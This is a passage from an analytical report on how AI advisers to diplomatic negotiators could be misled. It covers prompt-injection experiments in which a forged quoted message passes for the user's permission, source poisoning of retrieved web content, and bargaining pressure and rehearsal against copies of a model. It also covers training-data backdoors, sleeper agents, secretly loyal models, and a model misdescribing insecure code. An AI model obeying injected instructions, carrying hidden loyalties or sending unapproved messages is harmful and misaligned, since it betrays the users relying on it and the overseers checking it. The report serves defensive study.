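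Memory can also make an assistant safer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 300 scenarios in which a user lets an assistant handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague then asks for something outside that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the improper request 29.9% of the time with no earlier exchanges, and 7.0% of the time after a history of legitimate requests. The history apparently helped the model work out what the user had meant to allow.

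An attacker who can write part of that history could push in the opposite direction by first getting the assistant to comply with small requests. International talks can last for years, which leaves plenty of time for this.

### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better models can't fully solve the problem, because some attacks look exactly like legitimate requests.

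In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should process the refund if she has, but the email is an attack if she hasn't. The wording is the same in both cases, so the assistant can't tell them apart by reading the email more carefully.

The formal version has two possible states of the world, *w*₁, in which the approval is real, and *w*₂, in which the attacker invented it. Let *O*(*w*) be everything the assistant can observe, including the results of any checks it has made. If *O*(*w*₁) = *O*(*w*₂), the assistant must act with the same probability *p* in both. It then obeys the attacker with probability *p* and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. An assistant that acts 10% of the time stops 90% of attacks but also refuses 90% of genuine requests. Training can change *p*, but the two error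 rates will still add up to one.

This proof is sound, but it makes the substantial assumption that the two observations are identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem doesn't establish that such a pair exists in every deployment. Whether one does depends on what the assistant can verify. They expect such pairs to become common, on the informal argument that an attacker can invent endless situations while each method of checking covers only some of them.

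Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum developed, is one way to explain how attackers create these situations. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what authority it is shared. A negotiator may properly tell her minister her fallback position, for example. An attacker who wants it sent to someone else can lie about one of these five factors, such as by claiming that both delegations have agreed to exchange their limits at this stage.

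In the experiments, the user asked an email assistant only for a summary or something similar, and an attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given the assistant's standing instructions and wrote emails to it, revising them after each failure. It had three independent runs of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread. The assistant treated the forged message as the user's permission.

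The refined emails worked against another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails, and the first attempt succeeded 61.4% of the time. The researchers then sent the most successful emails, unchanged, to three other models. The table compares those results with the test of improper requests described above and with a third test, which involved no attacker. In the third test, a colleague's email combined a permitted task with a message to an outsider that the user hadn't approved.

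| Model | Sent an email after the refined attack | Obeyed an improper request, without history / with history | Sent the unapproved outside message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 29.9% / 7.0% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.3% | 36.2% / 24.5% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.3% | – | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 32.2% / 24.2% | – |

The last column is relevant even to a delegation that faces no hostile party. Some of the unapproved messages confirmed a commitment to a vendor or disclosed pay to a recruiter, and the models sent them partly because the requests arrived together with something legitimate. A plain statement that outside messages needed the user's approval eliminated the problem in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and cut it to 12% in GPT-5.2.

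The 96.7% figure measures how often the assistant sent an email without permission, which is very different from revealing a negotiating position. The attacker also knew the assistant's instructions and could see the result of each attempt. A counterpart would seldom have either advantage, although an intelligence service could practise on its own copy of the same commercial model. The 63.3% for reused emails is a better guide to what an attacker without these advantages could achieve, and it is still high. Given the gap between 0.67% and 96.7%, a good score against a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who keeps trying.

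These are the most recent measured rates I could find for widely used models. Their developers have since released newer models, which may do better or worse.

Filters didn't protect the assistant. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, with one version falsely claiming authority and the other not. Two of Meta's injection detectors could barely tell them apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Those detectors look for suspicious wording, which a polite false claim doesn't contain.

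The best reply to the impossibility argument is that designers can change what the assistant is able to observe. A digital signature would show whether a message really came from the head of department, and so would asking her. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention both remedies and say that defences are not futile. Their conclusion concerns fully autonomous agents, which have to decide without asking anyone.

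An AI adviser is in a better position because the negotiator still makes the decisions. If the other side's covering letter claims that her minister has already accepted Article 9, the adviser can report the claim and its source instead of acting on it, and she can phone the minister to check.

This reply works less well against a corrupted summary, because she can't ask about a clause that she doesn't know is there. But the impossibility argument doesn't really cover that case either. The adviser has the full draft, which determines whether there is a suspension clause, so the correct answer can't differ between two worlds with the same draft. An adviser that omits the clause because of a hidden instruction has made an avoidable mistake, and the proof doesn't show that better engineering couldn't prevent it.

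## Can the adviser be misled without being hacked?

An adviser that ignored every hidden instruction would still have to rely on some of what it reads. A hostile party can therefore mislead it without breaching any system, using ordinary text such as a false web page, a staged speech or an absurd opening offer. Negotiators used most of these tactics long before computers.

### Planted pages and empty topics

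Source poisoning means planting false or slanted material where the adviser will retrieve it. Web retrieval usually takes passages from just the top few search results, so an attacker only has to get pages ranked that high. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, points out that this works on the live web without altering the model, unlike planting material for a future model to learn from.

Companies already sell the necessary skill to advertisers as generative engine optimisation (GEO). Miller counts more than 50 firms that offer to get a client's material retrieved and cited by AI systems. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a demonstration on Chinese state television in which an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible specifications. He used special software to write more than ten fake articles about it, and within days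 two AI models ranked it highly.

The wristband was an easy case because it didn't exist, so nobody had published anything true about it. Researchers call a topic with few reliable sources a data void. Suppose the software copies ten passages into the context. Ten planted pages about the deputy head of State B's port authority might compete with only two others, while ten about who started a famous war would compete with many thousands, and the software might copy none of them.

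An attacker can also choose a name that hardly anyone else has written about. Lawfare gives examples from a campaign that accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, of buying luxuries with stolen Western aid. The false stories named a casino hotel in Cyprus, a Tuscan villa and a superyacht called My Legacy. Several chatbots repeated the stories as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

Much of a negotiator's research is on topics few people write about, such as mid-level officials or the internal politics of a fisheries ministry. A planted claim doesn't have to be sensational. In the port example, a few trade newsletters reporting that B's cabinet will refuse anything under 80 could produce the false minimum that costs A 10 a year, and fact-checkers would be unlikely to look at them.

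### How often chatbots repeat pro-Russian falsehoods

The most closely studied attempt at source poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. They republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but The Decoder reports that one of its sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Many analysts think the articles are intended for machines to read.

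The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* reports that leaked documents describe a Russian propaganda plan to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine. Researchers disagree about how well this works.

The dispute began with an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reused some of the audit's prompts a few weeks later and found a rate of 5%.

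Two studies from 2026 covered pro-Kremlin sources more broadly. The British think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) deliberately chose topics that mainstream outlets had not covered.

| Study | Questions | Models | Failure rate, as each study defined it |
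|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini and Claude | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, 416 answers | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | 5% |
| Miller, for Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims in three languages, 3,000 answers | GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.20, Mistral Small 3.2 and a Claude model | 16.6% |
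| GDI, October 2026 | Contested topics with little mainstream coverage, 128 answers per model | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | 70% and 71% |

These figures don't form a trend, because the studies used different questions and counted different things. infoDOCKET's *Russian Disinformation Floods AI Chatbots, Study Finds* (2025) reports that the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit debunked the false story 48.22% of the time and gave no real answer 18.22% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Al Jazeera's opinion piece *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* adds that two-thirds of the prompts were written to provoke falsehoods.

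The 5% study is also limited, since it ran on one day, in English, with only 13 prompts. Its most useful result is that all 34 Pravda citations came from the ten narrower prompts, about one for every nine answers. The other three prompts concerned claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and produced none. Most of the answers that cited the network treated the claims with caution, and only four used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

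Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than deliberate "grooming" of the models does. They argue that a falsehood gets through only if someone asks a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. That is reassuring for ordinary users, but less so for a negotiator's staff, who routinely ask such questions. It also matters little to the staff whether an attacker created the void or merely found it. The researchers accept that people can create voids artificially, as the inventor of the wristband did.

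GDI's 70% shows how bad results can get inside a void, but it includes contested claims as well as false ones and doesn't measure how often users end up there. The Demos result falls in between. Its 16.6% counts answers that endorsed the foundation's claims or presented them as a legitimate part of the debate. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that in a further 30.9%, the model discussed the topic without warning that the source was under sanctions. About 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

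OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model that was available only to developers, not through ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished product, which has extra checks. These are fair points about the public's exposure, but they are less reassuring for a foreign ministry, because a ministry that builds its own adviser starts from the developer version and has to add the checks itself. StateChat's reported replacement for Claude, GPT-4.1, comes from the same family as the OpenAI model that Demos tested.

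Other researchers have counted how often chatbots cite Russian sources rather than how often they repeat falsehoods. When the German broadcaster NDR put 30 questions to chatbots, they cited the Pravda network in two cases, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, found that 18% of answers cited Russian state-linked sources of any kind. The rate was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for openly manipulative ones, The Insider reports. An aide who asks why the other side is desperate for a deal may therefore get worse sources than one who asks whether the other side is desperate.

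The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further than these measurements. In Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?*, he predicts that any AI system that makes recommendations to a government will be hacked, and describes Russian manipulation of training data as already happening. The attempts look real, but the evidence that they change many answers is much weaker. None of the studies tested questions about what a delegation would look up, such as a counterpart's minimum terms, so it is unknown how often manipulation would change the answers that matter most here.

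### Staged speeches, leaks and votes

A counterpart could mislead the adviser with real events instead of false web pages. For example, B's foreign minister could give an angry speech about fishing rights he doesn't care about, and the newspapers would report it accurately.

According to Digital Watch, the Belfer researcher Posniak lists this kind of strategic misrepresentation among three technical problems his team still has to solve. The other two are that the institutions constraining states can change during the talks, and that many parties rarely share a coherent definition of success. The team's plans for the research phase include validating sources, which would help against a forged speech. This speech would still pass because the minister really gave it.

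A small calculation shows why the problem is hard. Suppose A starts out thinking B is equally likely to care most about fishing or most about ports. A government that puts fishing first would give such a speech with probability 0.8, and one that puts ports first with probability 0.2. After the speech, the probability that B puts fishing first rises to

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

If an adviser treats three such speeches as independent evidence, its estimate rises to 98%. But if a ports-first government would be just as likely to stage the speeches, they carry no information, and the estimate should stay at 50% however many speeches B gives. The calculation therefore depends on how likely B is to bluff, and B has a strong reason to hide that.

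Some evidence is harder to fake. A leak is easy to stage, while a parliamentary vote requires legislators to defend their choice at home and may limit what the government can sign later. A position that a country has held for 20 years is also more informative than last month's press releases, which is a good reason to give the adviser a record of countries' traditional positions. An adviser that retrieves mainly recent news would tend to give too much weight to signals that are easy to fake.

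Human analysts face the same problem and often get it wrong. Posniak's remark is an expert's judgement about current methods, and he didn't cite an experiment comparing software with experienced diplomats. An AI adviser could do better than a tired analyst if asked to consider whether each statement was staged. But a counterpart may be able to find out in advance which signals change the adviser's assessment, and this seems to be a new problem.

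### Opening offers, insults and stubbornness

Ordinary bargaining pressure can also work on language models. The evidence again comes from agents that negotiated on their own.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, warranty and delivery date. The researchers gave some agents a ranked list of what the other side wanted. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition with Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

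The agents understood the lists. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers identified the other side's priorities in their written reasoning with an accuracy above roughly 0.7. But this knowledge didn't help the agents much. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal, sellers who knew the buyer's priorities averaged 0.402, compared with 0.446 for sellers who didn't. Buyers averaged 0.719 against the informed sellers and 0.650 against the others. The informed sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting enough in return.

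The final price was much more strongly correlated with the first price either agent proposed than with how important price was to either side. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call anchoring. The result comes from 123 negotiations over one type of car. It is only a correlation because the agents chose their own opening prices, and an experiment that set the opening price at random would be more convincing.

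Cosentino and colleagues also had the agents write down, before each offer, what they would concede and what they would demand in return. Their deals were no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. Having an adviser fill in a sensible-looking template may therefore do little to protect it.

If an adviser has the same habits, B could open the port talks at 140 and expect the adviser to suggest a higher counteroffer. B could also pretend to care about an issue, get a concession on it, and trade it back for something it wants. Nobody appears to have tested that combination.

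Pressure can also be emotional. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI buyers haggle over consumer products with AI sellers. They told some sellers to beg for a higher price, some to insult and threaten the buyer, and some to refuse nearly every offer. They then trained one buyer, Qwen3-30B, by rewarding it for the money it saved.

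With a budget of *B*, a seller's cost of *C* and a final price of *P*, the reward for a deal was

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|.

In the port example, a price of 80 would score 0.5 and a price of 95 would score 0.125. Walking away scores 0, and a buyer that exceeds its budget gets a negative score. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, had no special training.

| Seller's manner | Qwen3-30B before training | Qwen3-30B after training | GPT-5.4 with high reasoning |
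|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.013 | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| Begging | −0.017 | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| Insulting | −0.158 | 0.499 | 0.126 |
| Unyielding | −0.369 | 0.117 | −0.001 |

Liu and colleagues blame "artificial empathy" for the general models' poor results against begging sellers. That looks doubtful for GPT-5.4, which did only about 0.02 worse against begging sellers than against neutral ones. Its results dropped far more against insulting sellers, and it gained nothing against stubborn ones.

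Some of that loss may be unavoidable. A seller that refuses nearly every offer will do well against any buyer, and there was no human buyer for comparison. But the untrained Qwen model's negative scores were avoidable, because it could have scored 0 by walking away. In one example it had a budget of $56, opened at $50 and went up to $56 on its second turn. After training, it opened at $10 for the same product and paid $30.

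A negotiator who uses an adviser has some protection, because she can ignore an insult or leave it out of her notes. Stubbornness is harder to filter out, since the adviser needs to know what the other side has refused. If the adviser responds to each refusal by recommending another concession, the negotiator may mistake that advice for an independent assessment of what the deal is worth.

### Practising on a copy

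Companies sell the same models to almost anyone, so a counterpart may be able to test its proposals before sending them. B could give its own copy of A's model a draft treaty, tell it to advise A, and see whether it recommends signing. B could then change the price, the order of the clauses or the tone of the covering letter, and try again hundreds of times.

This is an inference. None of the studies discussed here contains a case of a government doing it or tests it against a diplomatic adviser. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which a buyer learned by haggling repeatedly with a single seller model. Its score against that model rose from 0.013 to 0.766. Its score against GPT-5.4, which it had not practised against, rose from −0.274 to 0.408, so some of what it learned also worked on another model.

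Rehearsal would work best if the model gave the same answer each time. Alyukov and colleagues put the same prompts to several instances of each chatbot. Answers from the same chatbot differed in whether they supported a false claim in only 3–4% of comparisons for ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Grok-2, and in 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Advice on a treaty may vary more than answers to factual questions, but B could repeat each test and average the results.

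The copy wouldn't have A's files, instructions or reservation value. B would have to guess A's limit, and the highest price the copy accepted would mostly reflect that guess. Rehearsal is therefore a poor way to discover the limit, but a better way to find out which arguments and wordings make the model recommend a higher price whatever the limit is. Those findings would be less reliable if A had changed the model or given it unusual instructions.

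### Where bargaining ends and tampering begins

Diplomats have always tolerated a good deal of deception. A delegation may exaggerate how much it cares about fishing, keep quiet about its real limit or threaten to leave when it doesn't plan to. Practising on a copy of the other side's model also resembles the old custom of having a colleague play the opposing negotiator before the talks.

B has every right to argue that its quota formula is fair, and A can weigh that argument as a claim from B. Hiding an instruction in a draft treaty to make A's adviser leave out the suspension clause is different, because it alters a tool that belongs to A, which B has no right to do.

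Planted web pages fall between these cases. If B's ministry publishes its position under its own name, in a format that AI systems read easily, that is ordinary public diplomacy. If it invents an independent institute to publish the same claims, A can no longer discount them as coming from B. Carl Miller told Nilsson-Julien that GEO companies are quickly building skills that states could use, though they are not waging information warfare for states. He does use that term for the technical disguise that made the Foundation to Battle Injustice look like a genuine human rights group to the models.

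Governments planted stories in foreign newspapers long before AI, and their targets mostly treated this as something to guard against, not as a reason to end talks. This is better evidence of what states tolerate than of what they consider legitimate. The fake institute also deceives everyone else who looks up the subject, including people with no part in the negotiation.

The hardest case combines several of these methods. Suppose B rehearses with A's model and finds a wording of the suspension clause that the model consistently summarises as a routine safeguard. The clause is accurate, fully visible and free of hidden instructions. A lawyer might call this skilful drafting, since lawyers choose words with a particular reader in mind, but a security engineer might call it an attack because B chose the words for their effect on A's software.

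## Can the model be corrupted before it is delivered?

A counterpart that practises on a copy of an AI model leaves the ministry's model unchanged. A more ambitious attacker could change the model before the ministry installs it, much as Crypto AG's owners weakened cipher machines before selling them. The fisheries negotiator could then upload a genuine draft with no hidden instructions, ask a sensible question and still get slanted advice.

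### From training data to updates

Many people handle a model before it reaches a ministry, and some of them can still change it afterwards.

| Stage | What happens | Who could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web | Anyone who publishes online, and the staff who select the text |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on chosen examples turns the raw model into an assistant | The developer's staff, outside contractors who write examples, and governments that regulate the developer |
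| Packaging | Someone puts the weights into files and uploads them | The uploader, the distribution site, and anyone who posts a lookalike |
| Hosting | A company or the ministry runs the model | Whoever operates the computers |
| Updates | A new version replaces the old one | The supplier, and anyone who can put pressure on it |

Packaging is closest to an ordinary software problem. An attacker can upload a tampered model under a name similar to a well-known model's, and some file formats can carry code along with the weights, as the security blog Hive Security warns. A digital signature can show that a file is the one the developer released, but not that the developer trained the model honestly. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face, a main distributor of open models, reported no evidence of tampering with its public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

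A supplier that hosts the model can replace the weights or add standing instructions without changing anything on the ministry's own systems. StateChat's change from Claude to GPT-4.1 made the news, but a smaller change might not. A ministry can avoid unannounced changes by downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy, because the developer can't alter the ministry's copy. The research group FAR.AI points out in *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that the developer also can't repair the copy remotely.

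### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

Training-data poisoning means planting material in the data a model learns from to change the model's behaviour. An attacker can use it to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase, is present.

If every training document containing a certain phrase continues in the same unusual way after it, the model learns to do the same. Ordinary documents don't contain the phrase, so they do little to weaken the link. A tester who doesn't know the phrase sees the model behave normally.

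A counterpart can activate a backdoor by writing the trigger into its own draft. In the fisheries talks, the trigger could be an odd but innocent-looking term in Annex II. A filter that searches for hidden instructions would miss it, because the term isn't an instruction.

A backdoor can also leak information. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that sends out login credentials when its trigger is present, while the user gets the same answer as usual.

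### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that the percentage of training data an attacker controls hardly matters to whether poisoning succeeds. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage, which would make large models hard to poison because even a tiny percentage of their data is a huge amount of text.

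In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. They trained the largest on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens.

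The planted behaviour was harmless. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a number that is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at all four model sizes with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest one.

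Two further sets of experiments had similar results. In one, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Almost anyone could publish 250 web pages. Getting them into a developer's training set is less certain, but Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

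### Why diplomatic bias is harder to plant

Gibberish is about the simplest thing a model can learn to produce. A useful diplomatic backdoor would have to make the adviser, say, overstate B's minimum price while keeping the rest of its analysis believable. Souly and colleagues didn't test anything like this, and they leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned data.

They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards, so the 250 figure may not hold for the model a ministry would buy.

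The closest study to a direct comparison tested a much more harmful behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise it behaved normally. This took about 60,000 training conversations and worked in roughly 70% of test cases. They also built a simple backdoor, in which the model answered one fixed phrase with a declaration of love for the politician. That took fewer than 900 examples and worked every time.

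This large gap suggests that the planted behaviour matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to plant diplomatic bias. The loyal model had to learn to recognise a type of user, and probably also to overcome its earlier training against encouraging violence. Teaching a model to slightly favour one country might require less learning. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make an older model treat chosen words as negative. Choosing a country's name would produce a crude diplomatic bias, which a negotiator would probably notice sooner than a minimum price that was 20 too high.

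### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known paper on backdoors, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation but harmfully when the context contained a cue such as a different year (described in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). Safety training didn't reliably remove the backdoors, and training on deliberately provocative prompts could hide the harmful behaviour instead of removing it.

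Researchers have since become much better at finding simple backdoors, mainly by looking inside the model. A Microsoft scanner from 2026, *Trigger in the Haystack*, searches for a trigger without needing prior information about it or its effect. It caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

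The same paper describes probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. In controlled tests, probes detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with scores above 0.99 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. More specialised retraining has also removed some backdoors without anyone knowing the trigger.

A search for a backdoor's trigger can be useful even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions were phrases about deployment. None of them set off the backdoor, but an auditor could use them to decide where to look.

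This kind of search needs access to the model's internals, so a ministry that rents a closed model can't do it. A clean result also doesn't guarantee that a model has no backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites theoretical work on undetectable backdoors, and *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), which claims 92.5% accuracy for its detector, lists subtle propaganda among the things still to be tested.

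Hidden loyalties are very hard to find by questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques on their models. When they didn't use the politician's name, they found the loyalty in 0% of attempts, even when their questions drew on the circumstances that trigger it. When they used the name, the most successful combination of technique and model found it in 17% of attempts.

A delegation usually knows who would want to corrupt its adviser, so it could test for loyalty to the counterpart, the supplier's government and a few others. But this may not help much against a careful attacker. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, questions that named the party the model was loyal to revealed the loyalty at most 3.3% of the time.

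Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying each conversation was in samples of 100 from each training set. In the set that was 12.5% poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. In the set that was 3.125% poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was poisoned, and even one correct hit could start an investigation.

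The planted conversations encouraged political extremism, which is easy to recognise, but a conversation that describes one country's quota formula slightly too favourably would probably pass this check. Only people with access to the training data can run it, which for most commercial models means the supplier.

### The supplier's own interests

A supplier decides what its model learns, so it can slant the model without secretly tampering with the training data. It might do so because a government expects it to, even if it doesn't intend to harm a customer.

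SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Chinese regulations require generative AI to adhere to "core socialist values" and prohibit content that might undermine national unity. American suppliers also have reasons to please their government. Anthropic lost its place in StateChat, and a supplier that fears losing government work in the same way may be reluctant to offer a model that contradicts official policy.

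Foreign advertising money could create similar pressure. If a chatbot company sells advertising, a foreign government or state-owned company could become a valuable customer, and the chatbot company might then make its model less critical of that government. There seems to be no public evidence that this has affected a model diplomats use. An official system would probably carry no advertising, so the risk is greater for diplomats who use consumer chatbots on their own initiative.

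### What tests of DeepSeek found

Two American organisations have tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for political effects. The first, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a comparison in September 2025 of three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The absolute rates were lower than that ratio may suggest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, in one set of questions, V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. According to iHLS, CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history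 and politics. This bias would matter more to a delegation negotiating with China over a disputed border than to one leasing a port elsewhere.

CAISI also found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. A hostile party of any nationality could exploit this vulnerability to prompt injection.

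CAISI isn't neutral. It did the work under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results by declaring that "American AI dominates". The measurements may still be right, but it would help if somebody without a stake in the outcome repeated them.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have replied publicly, but Chinese officials had rejected related criticism earlier that year. In February a foreign ministry spokesman, asked about the attention DeepSeek was getting, opposed drawing ideological lines (Global Times, *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM on global attention and discussion*, 2025). In June the defence ministry dismissed as "slander and smear" an American official's claim that DeepSeek was helping China's military (Jiang, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*, 2025).

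The 2025 results are no longer a good guide to Chinese models in general. NIST reports that in 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, appeared potentially more robust against hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. The capability gap may also be small enough to tempt a ministry to use a Chinese model. CAISI's evaluation put DeepSeek's newer model, V4, eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

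The security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and added politically sensitive terms, such as "Falun Gong" or "Tibet", to some of the prompts. These terms could make insecure code 50% more likely, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, which reports 30,250 tests in total. In one example from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the model wrote invalid code that extracted users' data insecurely, yet described it as following "PayPal's best practices".

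CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek did this deliberately. Its researchers, quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, suggest that training the model to follow party values may have given it negative associations with these terms, which affected unrelated work. They told SecurityBrief UK that the effect is an average over many answers and won't appear in every one.

CrowdStrike has its own commercial interests. It sells security services, and DeepSeek's competitor OpenAI (2026) has since named it as an outside adviser. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have answered this finding either.

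Nobody appears to have tested whether politically sensitive words also make a model's treaty analysis worse, and treaty analysis is harder to score than code is for security flaws. If these words do have that effect, an AI adviser could give its worst analysis in the most politically sensitive disputes without anyone measuring the decline.

Political slant isn't confined to Chinese models. Lawfare discussed the CrowdStrike finding under a headline describing both DeepSeek and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, as toeing the party line. Models also differ in ways that don't match their country of origin. The models most inclined to escalate in the CSIS crisis tests included both American and Chinese ones, and CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* ranks DeepSeek as less inclined to escalate than those models. A ministry would learn more by testing a model on the kind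 of question the ministry will ask than by checking where its supplier is based.

### National models

A government that trusts no foreign supplier could use a model built at home. The Swiss model Apertus, built by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is a good test of how much this helps. Its developers publish the weights, training code, datasets and intermediate versions saved during training, according to *Apertus*, a post on an open-source forum. Developers of other open-weight models, such as Llama and Qwen, don't necessarily disclose their training data.

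Control over hosting is the clearest benefit. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how the canton runs Apertus in-house to translate sensitive documents. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court has a pilot, according to an interview published by the IT company ti&m. With in-house hosting, no outside supplier has to receive the documents, and none can replace the model overnight. A ministry could get the same benefits by running a foreign open-weight model on its own computers, but it would also be running any backdoor the developer had put in.

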